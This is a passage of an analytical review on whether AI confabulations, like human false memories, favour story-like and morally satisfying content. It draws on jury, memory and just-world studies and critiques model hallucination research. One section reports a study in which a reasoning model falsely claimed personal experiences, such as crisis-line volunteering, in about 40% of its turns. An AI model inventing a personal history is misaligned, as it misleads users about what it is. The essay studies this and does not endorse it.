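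When jurors can build more than one story, they usually accept the most coherent one. Pennington and Hastie count a story as coherent if it is complete, free of contradictions and plausible given what the juror knows about the world. A story can meet all three criteria even if its outcome is unjust, such as when a guilty man goes free.

In *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, Pennington and Hastie (1986) tested the idea on people from jury pools, who each decided a case alone. Interviews showed that jurors who chose different verdicts had built different stories from the same evidence, but did not differ systematically in how they understood the verdicts. In a follow-up study, participants read a list of sentences and said which ones they had heard at the trial. They were more likely to "recognise" a sentence that belonged to the story behind their own verdict, even when it had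 not been part of the evidence. They had evidently filled gaps in the testimony and then lost track of which parts they had supplied.

Neither study could show that the story caused the verdict, because a juror might decide on a hunch and build the story afterwards to justify it. Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, therefore varied how easy each side's story was to build. They reduced the evidence from a real murder trial to 100 sentences, 50 for the prosecution and 50 for the defence. They arranged each side's sentences either in "story order", which followed the original events, or in "witness order", which followed the testimony at the trial. 130 students acting as jurors each heard one of the four resulting combinations, always with the prosecution first, and then chose between murder and not guilty.

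| Share of mock jurors who chose "guilty" | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Jurors given the same 100 sentences voted guilty 78% of the time when only the prosecution's case was in story order, and 31% when only the defence's was. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had 32 or 33 jurors. The 95% interval around the 47-point difference would then be roughly 26 to 68 points, so there is clearly an effect, but its size is uncertain.

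Averaged across the table, story order helped the prosecution by about 22 points and the defence by about 26. It helped a story about a murderer about as much as a story about a man defending himself, as we would expect if jurors were drawn to coherent stories. The experiment can't rule out a preference for deserved outcomes, since freeing an innocent man is also a deserved outcome, but it gives no sign that jurors were simply looking for someone to punish.

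The results on confidence are harder to interpret. According to the story model, jurors should be less certain if they can see more than one coherent story. Yet jurors who heard both sides in story order were the most confident, whichever verdict they chose. Pennington and Hastie had not predicted this, although they took it as further evidence that the strength of the rival story matters. A simpler explanation is that people feel surer of a judgement when all the evidence was easy to follow. If so, confidence partly reflects the presentation, and the same may be true of readers' trust in a model's answers.

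People also change how they see evidence to make it fit together when they have no verdict to defend. In earlier research, students decided a complex legal case, and their views of the separate arguments shifted to fit the decision they were moving towards. Simon et al. (2004) found such shifts in participants who were told to put off the decision, in those who only had to memorise the case, and in those who only had to understand it. Self-justification therefore can't fully explain the shifts.

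### Invented explanations that turn into memories

Jurors who find the evidence insufficient can acquit, but witnesses sometimes face an interviewer who won't accept "I don't know". Ackil and Zaragoza recreated this situation in a 1998 experiment. *Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect* (Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues, 2023) reviews the research that followed.

In the original experiment, children and college students watched a nine-minute film clip containing a birthday celebration, a boat trip and an altercation. An interviewer then asked them about the clip, including details it had not shown. Some participants had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, while others answered only when they were certain. Later, all of them said whether they remembered seeing each detail in the film or only discussing it. Some of those who had been made to guess remembered seeing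 details they had made up.

During the interview, the participants know that they are guessing. They confabulate later, when they report the guess as a memory. One explanation is that people recognise real memories partly by the sights, feelings and setting they contain. Imagining an answer supplies some of these, and as the memory of the film fades, the invented detail becomes harder to tell from a real one.

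In 2008, Chrobak and Zaragoza extended the method to whole events. In their film, a camp counsellor stands up to make an announcement, loses her balance, knocks food off the table and gets a scolding from the camp leader. The interviewer falsely told some participants that a prank had caused the fall, and made them invent what the prank was, who played it and how. A week later, those who had been warned that some questions were about things that never happened did not mention the prank significantly more often than a control group given the same warning. After eight weeks, however, many participants described the prank when they recalled the film freely, including some who had rejected it at one week.

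In 2013, Chrobak and Zaragoza proposed a reason why an invention would gain ground while everything else fades. Under their explanatory role hypothesis, people are more likely to adopt an invention as a memory if it explains something they really saw, as the prank explains the fall and the scolding. *Mechanisms of eyewitness suggestibility* reports that their participants were especially likely to develop false memories of inventions that helped to explain outcomes they had witnessed. This is the closest the human research comes to showing that a good story makes people more likely to remember an invention as real.

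The prank also has a wrongdoer and a victim, the counsellor, so it is a moral story as well as an explanation. But the interviewer supplied the prank, and the participants only had to fill in the details. The experiment therefore shows that people can come to believe in a culprit after someone has pressed them to name one, but not that they would have thought of a culprit themselves rather than an accidental cause such as a wet floor.

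Chrobak and Groves came closer to separating the effect of explanation from the effect of feeling. They showed participants an event with a good, bad or neutral outcome and then suggested a false cause for it. Participants reported the false cause more often when it explained a good or bad outcome than when it explained a neutral one. Because this happened with bad outcomes too, a preference for pleasant stories can't account for it. A preference for deserved outcomes is harder to rule out. In one version, a counsellor had good fortune, and the suggested false cause was that she had done something impressive the day before, which both explains the good fortune and makes it deserved.

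Riesthuis and colleagues found 19 suitable studies of forced confabulation, in which people are made to answer even if they have to invent details. They got enough data from 12 of the studies, covering 1,387 participants and 25 results. Forced confabulation raised false memories by an average of 0.61 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 1.00. At that average, someone from the forced group has about a two-in-three chance of reporting more invented details than someone from the control group.

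The effect varies widely around that average. The true effect in a new study would be expected to fall between −0.84 and 2.05, so some versions of the experiment could produce the opposite result. The size of the effect also depends heavily on the study's design. Studies that compare each person's forced answers with new false details that first appear at the final test found an average effect of 1.12. Studies that compare separate groups of people averaged only 0.32, with an interval that includes zero.

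The questions may explain the gap between these figures. Asking "What logo was on the man's shirt?" implies that there was a logo, just as "Who saved the passengers?" implies that there was a rescuer. In two studies that could test this, even people who had not been forced to guess answered such questions more often if they had heard them before. Some of the apparent effect of inventing an answer may therefore come from the suggestion in the question.

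People may be more likely to repeat an invented answer if they chose to give it than if they were forced to. In experiments by Pezdek and colleagues, one group had to answer every question while another could say "I don't know". At the second interview, those who could decline were more likely to repeat their invented answers, by about 0.36 standard deviations. The comparison isn't fair, though, because the researchers excluded everyone in the voluntary group who had declined to answer. Those who remained may have believed their answers from the start.

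An interviewer's reaction can also strengthen the effect. Participants who heard "That's right" after a forced guess later reported the guess more consistently and more confidently than those who heard a neutral "O.K." Riesthuis and colleagues had too few usable results to calculate an average effect for this feedback. They also had too few, only three, to calculate an average difference between inventing a detail and inventing a whole event.

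The meta-analysis can't show how often people invent details unprompted. The experiments it covers mostly told people to guess, and they asked about things that had never happened, so they measure how often a forced answer turns into a false memory. Sui and colleagues, who argue that language models' confabulations resemble human storytelling, nonetheless cite it for the claim that healthy people commonly fictionalise details without meaning to.

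### Remembering what people deserved

The research on coherence reveals little about who comes out of a story well, so we need experiments in which the facts violate people's sense of justice. The social psychologist Melvin Lerner proposed that people need to believe the world is just and adjust their view of events to protect that belief. In a 1966 experiment, Lerner and Simmons found that people who watched an innocent person suffer sometimes thought less of that person. People can also judge themselves this way. In 1973, Rubin and Peplau found that self-esteem fell among people who had just heard that the army would draft them for the Vietnam War, compared with those who escaped the draft.

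In *The effects of justice motivation on memory for self- and other-relevant events*, Callan, Kay and colleagues (2009) tested whether this need also distorts memory. In their first study, students read that a man named Roger Wilson had won $18.42 million in a lottery. In one version of the article, Roger worked hard, smiled at everyone and left big tips. In the other, he was lazy and unpleasant and never tipped. The students then read a second article, about coffee, before trying to recall the prize. They were given a hint that it was between $17.49 million and $20.49 million.

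Students who had read about the pleasant Roger remembered an average prize of $18.46 million, which is almost exactly right, while those who had read about the unpleasant Roger remembered $18.18 million. The difference of $280,000 is large compared with the spread of the answers, but only about 1.5% of the prize. It also comes from just 34 students, and its 95% interval is roughly $90,000 to $470,000. In a second version of the study, with a prize of $46 million and seven amounts to choose from, students again chose lower amounts for the unpleasant winner.

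This doesn't yet show a concern for justice, because people may simply associate good things with good people. Callan and colleagues cite earlier work in which students remembered higher grades for a likeable classmate than for an unlikeable one. So in the next study, 67 students read about Roger and then watched a video of a young woman living with HIV. Half learned that her treatment had worked, and half that she would go on suffering. They then tried to recall Roger's prize.

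The woman had nothing to do with the lottery, but her story affected how large a prize students remembered. When Roger was unpleasant, students who had learned that she would go on suffering recalled a prize $831,200 smaller than those who had learned of her recovery. When he was pleasant, the difference was $59,000. Callan and colleagues conclude that one injustice made people more eager to correct another. How students said the article had made them feel did not explain the result.

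In the same study, the original finding did not recur among students who had learned of the woman's recovery. Roger's character made no difference to the prize they remembered. Callan and colleagues suggest that the happy ending had already satisfied the students' sense of justice. This explanation is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the data. A control group that watched no video about the woman would have helped test it, because the students in the first study had shown the effect without any added injustice.

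The other two studies concerned people's own luck. In one, 156 students learned that the digits of their identification number had made them eligible or ineligible for a desirable experiment. They then listed either good or bad deeds they had done recently. The lucky students remembered more good deeds than the unlucky ones. The unlucky students remembered somewhat more bad deeds, but that difference could more easily have been due to chance (p = 0.09).

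Good luck might also simply remind people of good things. To test whether fairness was involved, Callan and colleagues asked 32 students to recall three bad deeds, either their own or someone else's. A coin toss then decided who had to stay and do a dull task for another 25 minutes. The losers who had recalled their own bad deeds thought the toss was fairer than the other losers did, and even fairer than the winners who had recalled their own bad deeds did. This supports the link with fairness, although the study measured opinions about a coin toss, not memories.

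These studies provide direct evidence of a modest pull towards deserved outcomes. The samples were small and the delays short. Everyone still remembered Roger winning the lottery, and the range in the hint left no room to say otherwise. Remembering an undeserved prize as 1.5% smaller is a much weaker distortion than inventing an ending in which the bad man loses everything. Callan and colleagues suspected that the distortion might grow as memories fade, but they did not test it.

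Some people seem to have the opposite tendency. *Processing of unjust and just information* (Baumert et al.) describes research on people who are especially sensitive to injustice. After a reminder of injustice, they were more likely than others to interpret an ambiguous situation as unjust, and they remembered unjust events more accurately. If they read the steamer's line in the port register, they might well imagine a guilty owner who goes unpunished.

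### Filling the empty role

Callan's students adjusted an outcome to suit a person whose character they already knew. The psychologist Kurt Gray and his colleagues have studied what people do when a moral story is missing a person. They argue that people understand wrongdoing through a template with two roles, someone who does harm and someone who suffers it. When one role is empty, people tend to fill it, which Gray calls dyadic completion.

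*The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* (Gray, Schein and Ward, 2014) reported five studies of acts that hurt nobody but that many people condemn. Participants tended to see victims in these acts anyway. Thinking about the acts also brought harm to mind and made people perceive more suffering. The researchers concluded that people perceive the harm intuitively rather than working it out afterwards to defend their disapproval.

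The reverse gap, suffering with nobody to blame, is closer to the case of the steamer. In *Blaming God for Our Pain* (2010), Gray and Daniel Wegner described an experiment about a family whose picnic ends in a flood. Some participants read that a dam worker caused the flood, while others read of no human cause. The outcome also varied, from a spoiled lunch to the death of the whole family. People were most likely to attribute the event to God when the family died and no human was responsible. A sinking that kills forty people and has no known cause also leaves nobody to blame, and a negligent owner would fill that gap.

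Gray and Wegner's *Moral Typecasting* (2009) found over seven studies that people see those who do good or evil as less easily helped or hurt, and those who suffer as less capable of doing right or wrong. Participants were willing to inflict more pain on someone who did good than on someone who did nothing. If the same habit shapes how people invent stories, they would rarely make a brave mate the ship's most pitiable victim as well.

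In 2018 Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments around the world, reproduced one of the typecasting effects. But that experiment compared how people judge an adult and a baby, and people have good reasons, mostly unrelated to moral roles, to hold a baby less responsible. Dyadic completion is more disputed. Jonathan Haidt and other moral psychologists hold that people condemn some acts as disgusting or disrespectful without seeing any harm in them, and name a victim only when asked for a reason.

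If Gray and his colleagues are right, people tend to fill in a missing wrongdoer or victim in a moral story. This differs from a wish for justice, because the story is complete whether or not anyone catches the wrongdoer. It also isn't evidence that people are drawn to pleasant stories, since it adds suffering and blame to situations that had none.

### Do patients confabulate a better life?

The main evidence that people tend to fill gaps with pleasant stories comes from patients who confabulate after brain damage, often at the front of the brain. A man who has been in hospital for weeks may say that he is about to leave for the office. The neuropsychologist Aikaterini Fotopoulou and her colleagues have argued that such false memories tend to replace an unhappy present with something better. In *Wishful Reality Distortions in Confabulation* (2004), they described a patient whose confabulations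 were mostly more pleasant than the reality they replaced.

One patient's remarks can't show what he would have said about somebody else. In *Self-Serving Confabulation in Prose Recall* (2008), Fotopoulou and colleagues asked patients to recall short stories that were pleasant, unpleasant or neutral, and that concerned either the patient or another person. Confabulating patients tended to recall the unpleasant stories about themselves as more pleasant than they were, and did so more than healthy people or patients with memory loss alone. If this bias mainly protects a patient's view of himself, it gives little reason to expect people to fill a gap in the evidence by assuming that strangers on a steamer were saved.

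But Bajo, Fleminger and Kopelman found in *Confabulations Are Emotionally Charged, but Not Always for the Best* (2010) that their patients' false memories often carried emotion, which could be unpleasant as well as pleasant. *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* measured, in healthy volunteers, the brain activity that helps people tell whether a memory belongs to the present moment, a process that fails in some confabulating patients. The activity was the same for pleasant pictures as for neutral ones. This counts against one way a bias towards pleasant false memories could arise, but the volunteers were not confabulating, so it doesn't show that patients have no such bias.

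A patient's confabulations could also be pleasant for reasons other than wishful thinking. Most people hospitalized with a brain injury had better days before it, so a patient who mistakes a memory of an ordinary working day for today will believe something more pleasant than the truth. To separate this from wishful thinking, researchers would need patients whose lives had improved since the period they were remembering. In those patients, confusion about time would produce false memories that are worse than the present.

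*The Impact of Emotion and Sex on Fabrication and False Memory Formation* reviews research suggesting that healthy people are more prone to absorb misinformation about negative events than about neutral or positive ones. It is unclear whether the same is true of details people invent themselves. Most forced-confabulation experiments can't answer this because participants see an unpleasant event, with no pleasant one for comparison.

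## Are models' false answers more story-like than their true ones?

If language models have picked up the human habit of filling gaps with stories, their false answers should be more story-like, or higher in narrativity, than their true ones. Higher narrativity alone wouldn't show that the answers lean towards heroes or deserved endings, but it is easier to measure than moral content. Sui and colleagues appear to have been the first to measure this directly, in 2024. They took three collections of conversations whose replies were already labelled for hallucinations, scored each reply for narrativity, and compared the average scores of replies with and without hallucinations.

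### Scoring replies from 0 to 1

The scores came from a version of ELECTRA, a model that analyses text instead of writing it. Sui and colleagues trained it further on Reddit posts that experts had marked as stories or non-stories. They tested several classifiers of this kind on labelled texts and found that a random story outscored a random non-story 81 to 85% of the time. They chose among the classifiers by reading through the scores each one gave to conversations, but they report no accuracy figure for conversations. A chat reply is often only a sentence or two long, so a classifier has less text to work from than in a typical Reddit story.

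False replies had the higher average score in all three collections.

| Collection | False replies | True replies | Standardised difference | Chance that a random false reply outscores a random true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.620 | 0.518 | 0.56 | 65% |
| HaluEval | 0.655 | 0.638 | 0.11 | 53% |
| BEGIN | 0.658 | 0.561 | 0.52 | 64% |

The standardised difference is the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores within each group vary. In FaithDial the gap is 0.102 and the standard deviation is about 0.18, which gives 0.56. Researchers often call 0.5 a medium difference and 0.2 a small one. The last column assumes the scores are roughly bell-shaped, and 50% in that column would mean no difference. Replies that mixed supported and unsupported content scored between the two groups, at 0.606 in FaithDial and 0.612 in BEGIN.

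The HaluEval result is weaker than its averages suggest. The median scores are nearly equal, at 0.669 for false replies and 0.664 for true ones. At the upper quartile, true replies scored higher, at 0.768 compared with 0.759. False replies have the higher average mainly because more of the true replies had very low scores.

Sui and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that uses a reply's narrativity score to predict whether it is false. The link was statistically significant, but with 43,842 replies even a very weak link would be. By their coefficients, increasing the score from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the predicted chance that a reply is false from 66.5% to 67.8%. Even a reply with a score of zero has a 59% predicted chance of being false, because about 68% of the replies in the data contain a hallucination. Using the model to classify replies as true or false would therefore label every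 reply false.

### Do the more story-like replies hang together better?

Sui and colleagues argue that confabulation reflects an impulse to make information cohere as a story. To test part of this idea, they scored each reply with DEAM, an automatic measure trained to distinguish natural conversations from ones whose meaning researchers had deliberately disrupted. Replies with higher narrativity tended to have higher coherence scores, but the pseudo R-squared, a rough measure of how much the narrativity score improves the predictions, was only 0.004, where zero means no improvement. Predicted coherence rises from about 0.650 to 0.658 when narrativity rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

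In their abstract, Sui and colleagues describe hallucinated replies as more coherent than true ones. But their analysis links coherence only to narrativity, and too weakly to support a conclusion about falsehood. They also caution that they can't say whether narrativity causes coherence.

DEAM measures conversational coherence, which is different from narrative coherence. A reply could follow naturally from the question and still tell a story that contradicts itself. Asking a language model to judge narrative coherence directly isn't a dependable alternative, at least with older models. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (De Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) used 25 pairs of short stories that were nearly identical, except that one story in each pair contained a contradiction, such as a vegetarian ordering a cheeseburger. Four of the six models rated the coherent stories less than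 one point higher than the contradictory ones on a seven-point scale, although the models' internal activity at the contradictory sentence distinguished the two versions about 80% of the time.

### Who wrote the false replies?

People, not language models, wrote all the FaithDial replies that Sui and colleagues scored. The replies came from an earlier project, Wizard of Wikipedia, in which pairs of people chatted about a topic and one of them could see a passage from Wikipedia. Other workers later labelled whether the passage supported each reply. The FaithDial difference, the largest in the table, therefore shows that people's unsupported replies are more story-like than their supported ones. Models may learn this pattern from human conversation, but FaithDial can't show whether they do.

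The collection that Sui and colleagues call BEGIN mixes human and model text. It comes from *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022), which examined 200 human replies and 600 model replies from each of three sets of conversations. The researchers had trained the models, GPT-2, DoHA and CTRL, to imitate the human conversations. All three are much weaker than today's chatbots. In the Wizard of Wikipedia conversations, 62% of the human replies contained at least some unsupported content, compared with 81% of GPT-2's replies and 36% of those from CTRL, which was designed to stay close to the source. Sui and colleagues averaged the human and model replies together, so their BEGIN result can't show how much of the difference comes from models.

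In *HaluEval*, a model wrote all the false replies, but only because it was told to. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for a reply that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect" and told it how to make each reply false, usually by replacing a person or thing with a very similar one. In their example, a user asks who directed *The Dark Knight* and what else he has made. The false reply replaces Christopher Nolan with Steven Spielberg and leaves the rest of the true reply unchanged.

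In 8,330 of the 10,000 false replies in HaluEval's dialogue section, the part Sui and colleagues used, ChatGPT replaced a detail with a highly similar one. Changing one director's name for another hardly affects how story-like a reply is, so it isn't surprising that HaluEval showed the smallest difference. Even that difference may come from style rather than falsehood, because the true replies came from existing conversations between people, while ChatGPT wrote the false ones.

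None of the three collections therefore lets us compare a model's unprompted inventions with the same model's true answers. Another section of HaluEval comes closer. Li and colleagues collected ChatGPT's answers to 5,000 ordinary requests and had people mark any unsupported content, which they found in 977 of the answers (19.5%). In one of these, asked for the oldest photo of a cat, ChatGPT described a daguerreotype called "Cat with Blue Ribbon", which it said Antoine Claudet took in 1840. The answer supplies details such as a title and a date, but nobody in it does anything good or bad.

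Anyone with the classifier could score these answers. With 977 answers that contain unsupported content and 4,023 that don't, the standardised difference between the two groups would have a 95% margin of error of only about 0.07. The comparison would still have problems, because Li and colleagues deliberately kept the requests on which ChatGPT's answers varied most, and because some types of request call for more narrative answers than others. Comparing only answers to similar requests would help.

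### Chatty replies and long ones

The labels are also a problem, because these collections count anything the supplied passage doesn't support as a hallucination, even if it is true. Suppose two people are discussing New York, and one of them, who has a passage about its five boroughs, writes, "I went there with my sister last summer and we got lost in Queens." Her reply is a small story, with two characters, a setting and a mishap, and it counts as a hallucination even if the trip really happened.

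Replies like this are very common in the data. Dziri and colleagues sorted the unsupported human replies by what the speaker was doing. Across the three sets of conversations, 50.9% to 61.5% of these replies were "disclosure" (personal opinions, experiences and feelings). GPT-2 and DoHA used disclosure even more. CTRL's training discouraged pronouns such as "I", and its unsupported replies mostly made factual claims.

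Vague replies can also widen the gap between false and true answers. Dziri and colleagues put empty remarks such as "Sounds good" in a separate category, but Sui and colleagues counted every reply without a hallucination label as true. Such remarks are unlikely to resemble a story, so they probably lower the average for the true group.

Personal chat could explain the whole difference in narrativity between false and true replies in FaithDial. Suppose that personal remarks have an average narrativity of 0.72 and all other replies 0.52, whether or not the passage supports them. If half of the false replies are personal and none of the true ones are, the false replies will average 0.62 and the true ones 0.52. Sui and colleagues found almost exactly these averages, yet in this made-up example falsehood itself has no effect on narrativity. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare false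 and true replies separately for personal and factual remarks.

Length could have a similar effect, because a longer reply has more room for a sequence of events and more chances to include something unsupported. Sui and colleagues predict falsehood from the narrativity score alone, without adjusting for length. HaluEval's instructions allowed only about five extra words in false trivia answers and false summaries, but set no such limit for dialogue.

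Chattiness isn't always a flaw in the measurement, because a chatty answer can include invented memories. A language model has no personal past, so if it mentions a trip with its sister, the remark is always a confabulation. *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026) reports that a reasoning model invented a life story for itself in about 40% of its turns when users described an experience of their own and invited it to respond in kind. The rate was close to zero with different test material, which encouraged users' reliance on the model but didn't invite it to share anything.

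In one of the paper's examples, a model falsely claims to have volunteered on a crisis line for young people. This is a moral storyline because it casts the model as a rescuer. But the 40% figure includes invented life stories of every kind, even neutral ones such as growing up around elderly people.

Sui and colleagues didn't code heroes, villains or endings in any of the three collections, so their results support at most the claim that unsupported replies are more story-like. For language models, even that claim rests on a mixture of replies from old models, human chat and falsehoods written on request.

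### Removing the parts of a model that respond to stories

A more direct test of whether storytelling drives confabulation is to weaken a model's storytelling and see whether it becomes more truthful. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* on two small models from 2024, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They also searched the much older GPT-2 for narrative components, but it performed too poorly to include in the writing and truthfulness tests.

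The researchers first needed to find the parts of each model that respond to narrative. They used more than 13,000 short passages from 18 genres, including fairy tales, memoirs and legal texts. Language models rated each passage from 1 to 5 on three qualities: whether it follows a few characters throughout, whether events follow one another clearly, and whether a reader can picture its world. A passage's narrativity was the average of its three ratings. These ratings agreed well with human ratings on a smaller set of passages.

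Liu and colleagues then recorded which components of the models became more active as narrativity rose. They looked at three kinds of component and had the most success with features, which they extracted with a sparse autoencoder. They kept every feature whose activity had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with narrativity, which left 2,529 features in Gemma (0.6% of the total) and 1,211 in Llama (0.1%).

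To check that the models use these features, the researchers removed the features' contribution and measured how well each model could still predict text. They used 394 human-rated passages that had not been part of the search. The more story-like the passage, the more the removal hurt prediction, with correlations of 0.86 for Gemma and 0.84 for Llama. Removing equal numbers of randomly chosen features gave correlations close to zero.

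Automatically generated descriptions link some of the selected features to emotions, physical spaces or sequences of events, but they link many others to grammar or punctuation. The description of one strongly correlated Gemma feature is "punctuation and sentence endings". Stories are punctuated differently from legal texts, so the search probably picked up some features of style as well as features of narrative.

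#### What happened to the stories

Liu and colleagues then gave the models 900 prompts, half asking for a story and half for an explanation of the same topic. After they removed the narrative features, the average narrativity of the output fell by about 1.5 points on the five-point scale for Gemma and 1.3 for Llama. Removing random features lowered it by only 0.4 and 0.1. The difference from random removal was statistically significant for all three qualities in both models.

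In one prompt, the researchers asked Llama for a story about repairing a bicycle. The intact model wrote about a rider who swerves away from a car, hits a pothole and falls off. After the researchers removed only the features most closely tied to characters, the model began, "Repairing a bicycle is a task that requires patience", and continued like a manual.

Three of the researchers also compared 90 pairs of Llama's stories without knowing which features had been removed for each story. In 78 pairs, at least two of them found the story written after random removal more story-like. Removal made the writing worse in general, and many outputs were repetitive, but the drop in narrativity remained when the researchers left out repetitive and very short outputs.

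Without its storytelling features, Llama produced some short outputs that looked like abstentions, such as "I don't know what to write about a disappearance." The prompt asked for fiction, so this reply shows a failure to start a story, not an admission of ignorance about a fact. A test of abstention would need factual questions that the model can't answer.

#### What happened to the false answers

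Liu and colleagues ran three tests of whether removal made the models favour true answers. They compared the probabilities each model gave to ready-made true and false answers, instead of letting the models write freely. The table gives the change in the percentage of items on which the model favoured the true answer, relative to the change after random removal, with 95% intervals.

| Test | False answers in the test | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
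|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | +2.8 ± 2.2 | +2.5 ± 2.2 |
| FaithDial | People's unsupported replies | −2.0 ± 1.2 | −0.7 ± 1.1 |
| BEGIN | Models' unsupported replies | +0.5 ± 1.6 | +0.5 ± 1.4 |

If narrative features drove confabulation, all the numbers should be positive. They are positive on TruthfulQA, but both are negative on FaithDial, and they are close to zero on BEGIN. Liu and colleagues call the results inconsistent.

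They also removed the two other kinds of narrative component, attention heads and neurons, bringing the total to 18 comparisons on these tests. The interval excludes zero in four of them, while chance alone would produce about one. But two of those four are gains on TruthfulQA and the other two are losses on FaithDial.

FaithDial is probably the most informative of the three tests for Sui and colleagues' argument. It compares people's unsupported replies with versions that other people edited to fit the source. Sui and colleagues found that the unsupported originals tended to be more story-like, so removing a model's narrative features should have made it favour them less often. Yet Gemma favoured them slightly more often after this removal than after a random one.

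The gains on TruthfulQA are also hard to interpret. Its questions elicit popular misconceptions, which a model may have learned from its training text, so a false answer may repeat one rather than fill a gap in the evidence. Both models also did poorly before any removal. Gemma chose the true answer 25.0% of the time and Llama 28.9%, compared with 22.6% for random guessing.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the results are mixed because the tests define false answers so differently. TruthfulQA uses misconceptions that people collected, FaithDial uses human replies, and BEGIN uses replies from models. This BEGIN, a collection of about 12,000 replies, comes from *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021). Sui and colleagues scored a different collection under the same name. Narrative features might contribute to some kinds of invention but not others.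 Liu and colleagues add that choosing between fixed answers differs from writing one, and they recommend repeating the tests with free writing.

Removing narrative features made the models worse at choosing the sensible ending for a four-sentence English story. Accuracy fell by 9.1 points more than after random removal for Gemma, and by 6.4 points more for Llama. On elementary science questions, removing narrative features did no more damage than random removal. So the models rely on these features to understand stories, but there is no clear sign that they rely on them to produce falsehoods.

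Researchers might get a clearer answer by starting from invention instead of narrative. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder looked for patterns of internal activity that accompany invented facts about things unknown to a model, and found that they could alter the model's behaviour by adjusting those patterns. If researchers used this method to increase invention and the answers also became more story-like, that would be better evidence of a link between the two than either study has produced so far. They could also code the answers for moral roles.

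### Elaborate inventions and brief ones

Averages can hide a mixture of elaborate stories and short wrong answers. *The Character of Confabulation*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, separates the two using a distinction from clinical psychology. Kopelman drew this distinction in a 1987 study of patients with Korsakoff's syndrome and Alzheimer's disease. "Spontaneous" confabulation is confident, elaborate and internally coherent, while "provoked" confabulation consists of shorter wrong answers to direct questions.

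The paper replaces Kopelman's observations with three measurements. The first is token-level entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few possible next words. The paper treats low entropy as a sign of confident delivery. The second is an elaboration ratio, a stand-in for how much narrative the model builds around its answer. The third is the gap between the model's reported and actual confidence, used as a sign of poor self-monitoring. The paper uses these measurements to sort answers into six categories. On 50 answers, the automatic sorting agreed with hand labels with a kappa of 0.71, on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha.

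The researchers tested one very small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on trivia questions. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, 29% of its answers were spontaneous confabulations and 37% were provoked ones, so the provoked kind, which is brief, made up more than half of its confabulations. Reasoning increased confabulation, but it also raised the share of correct answers from 3% to 17%.

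The sample was small, at 200 answers. If half came from each setting, the 95% intervals around the 29% and 37% would each extend about nine points either way, so we couldn't be sure that brief inventions really were more common.

The clinical labels also fit the experiment awkwardly. Every answer responded to a direct question, so all of them were provoked in Kopelman's sense, and "spontaneous" here describes only an answer's style. The two percentages don't show whether the model's correct answers were less elaborate than its false ones. An elaborate answer can also consist entirely of neutral filler.

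### Repeating the comparison on current models

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated Sui and colleagues' comparison on current models. Their later study of masked timelines didn't compare the narrativity of false and true answers. The experiments they had planned would test whether people benefit from story-like confabulations, not whether false answers are more story-like than true ones.

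The results for GPT-2 and the 2023 version of ChatGPT may not apply to newer models, which have had far more preference training. That training could make their answers either drier or more polished. Many newer models also decline to answer some questions, and we don't know whether the answers they still make up are more story-like than the ones they now avoid.

A new study could ask a model a set of factual questions many times each and keep only those it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Comparing the right and wrong answers to each question would hold the subject and the writer constant, and the researchers could adjust for length. But such questions mostly yield what Kim and colleagues call semantic illusions, rather than inventions that fill a gap in the evidence. When the information is missing, the model may never give a true answer to compare. The researchers would then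 have to supply the missing document in some sessions and withhold it in others, as in the test with full and cut files on each shipwreck.

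## Which endings and characters do models favour when they write fiction?

Studies of fiction often record who behaves well and how things turn out, which the studies of narrativity didn't. Fiction also shows which plots a model produces by default, because a short story about a sinking steamer, for example, has no facts to match. The hero, the culprit and the ending all come from the wording of the request and the model's own tendencies.

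The fiction models write is only indirect evidence about how they answer factual questions. A brave ship's mate in a short story isn't a confabulation, because the user asked for an invention. A request for a story also invites the model to write like a storyteller, while a line from a port register may not. Researchers compare models' fiction with human fiction, not with real events, so a model could write happier endings than novelists do and still describe real shipwrecks soberly.

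### Happier endings than the films

The clearest early figures come from film plots. In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected Wikipedia synopses of 819 recent films, leaving out well-known ones that a model might remember. They reworded each title and opening to remove identifying names, then had GPT-4 write a synopsis of about the same length from these and the genre.

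Sixteen trained annotators, all with a background in English or story analysis, labelled 440 of the synopses. Three annotators read each synopsis and chose one of seven story arcs, which trace how the main character's fortunes rise and fall. Their agreement was fairly good, with a kappa of 0.62.

| Story arc | Human synopses | GPT-4 synopses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual fall | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Fall, rise, then final fall | 9.3% | 1.7% |
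| Gradual rise | 4.4% | 13.0% |

The two falling arcs made up almost a quarter of the human plots but only 3% of GPT-4's. If people and GPT-4 each wrote about half of the 440 synopses, the 95% interval around the 13-point gap in gradual falls runs from roughly 8 to 18 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In more than half of GPT-4's plots, a character in a good position gets into trouble and finds a way out. This was also the most common arc in the human plots. GPT-4 also placed the main setback and the climax earlier, which left less room for suspense.

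An arc describes what happens to the main character, not whether he deserves it. A story in which a cruel shipowner loses everything counts as a gradual fall, though many readers would find it satisfying, and one in which a swindler gets rich and keeps the money counts as a gradual rise. The figures are therefore good evidence that GPT-4's fiction tilts positive, but they are evidence of moral closure only to the extent that its main characters were decent people.

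### Small towns and lighthouses

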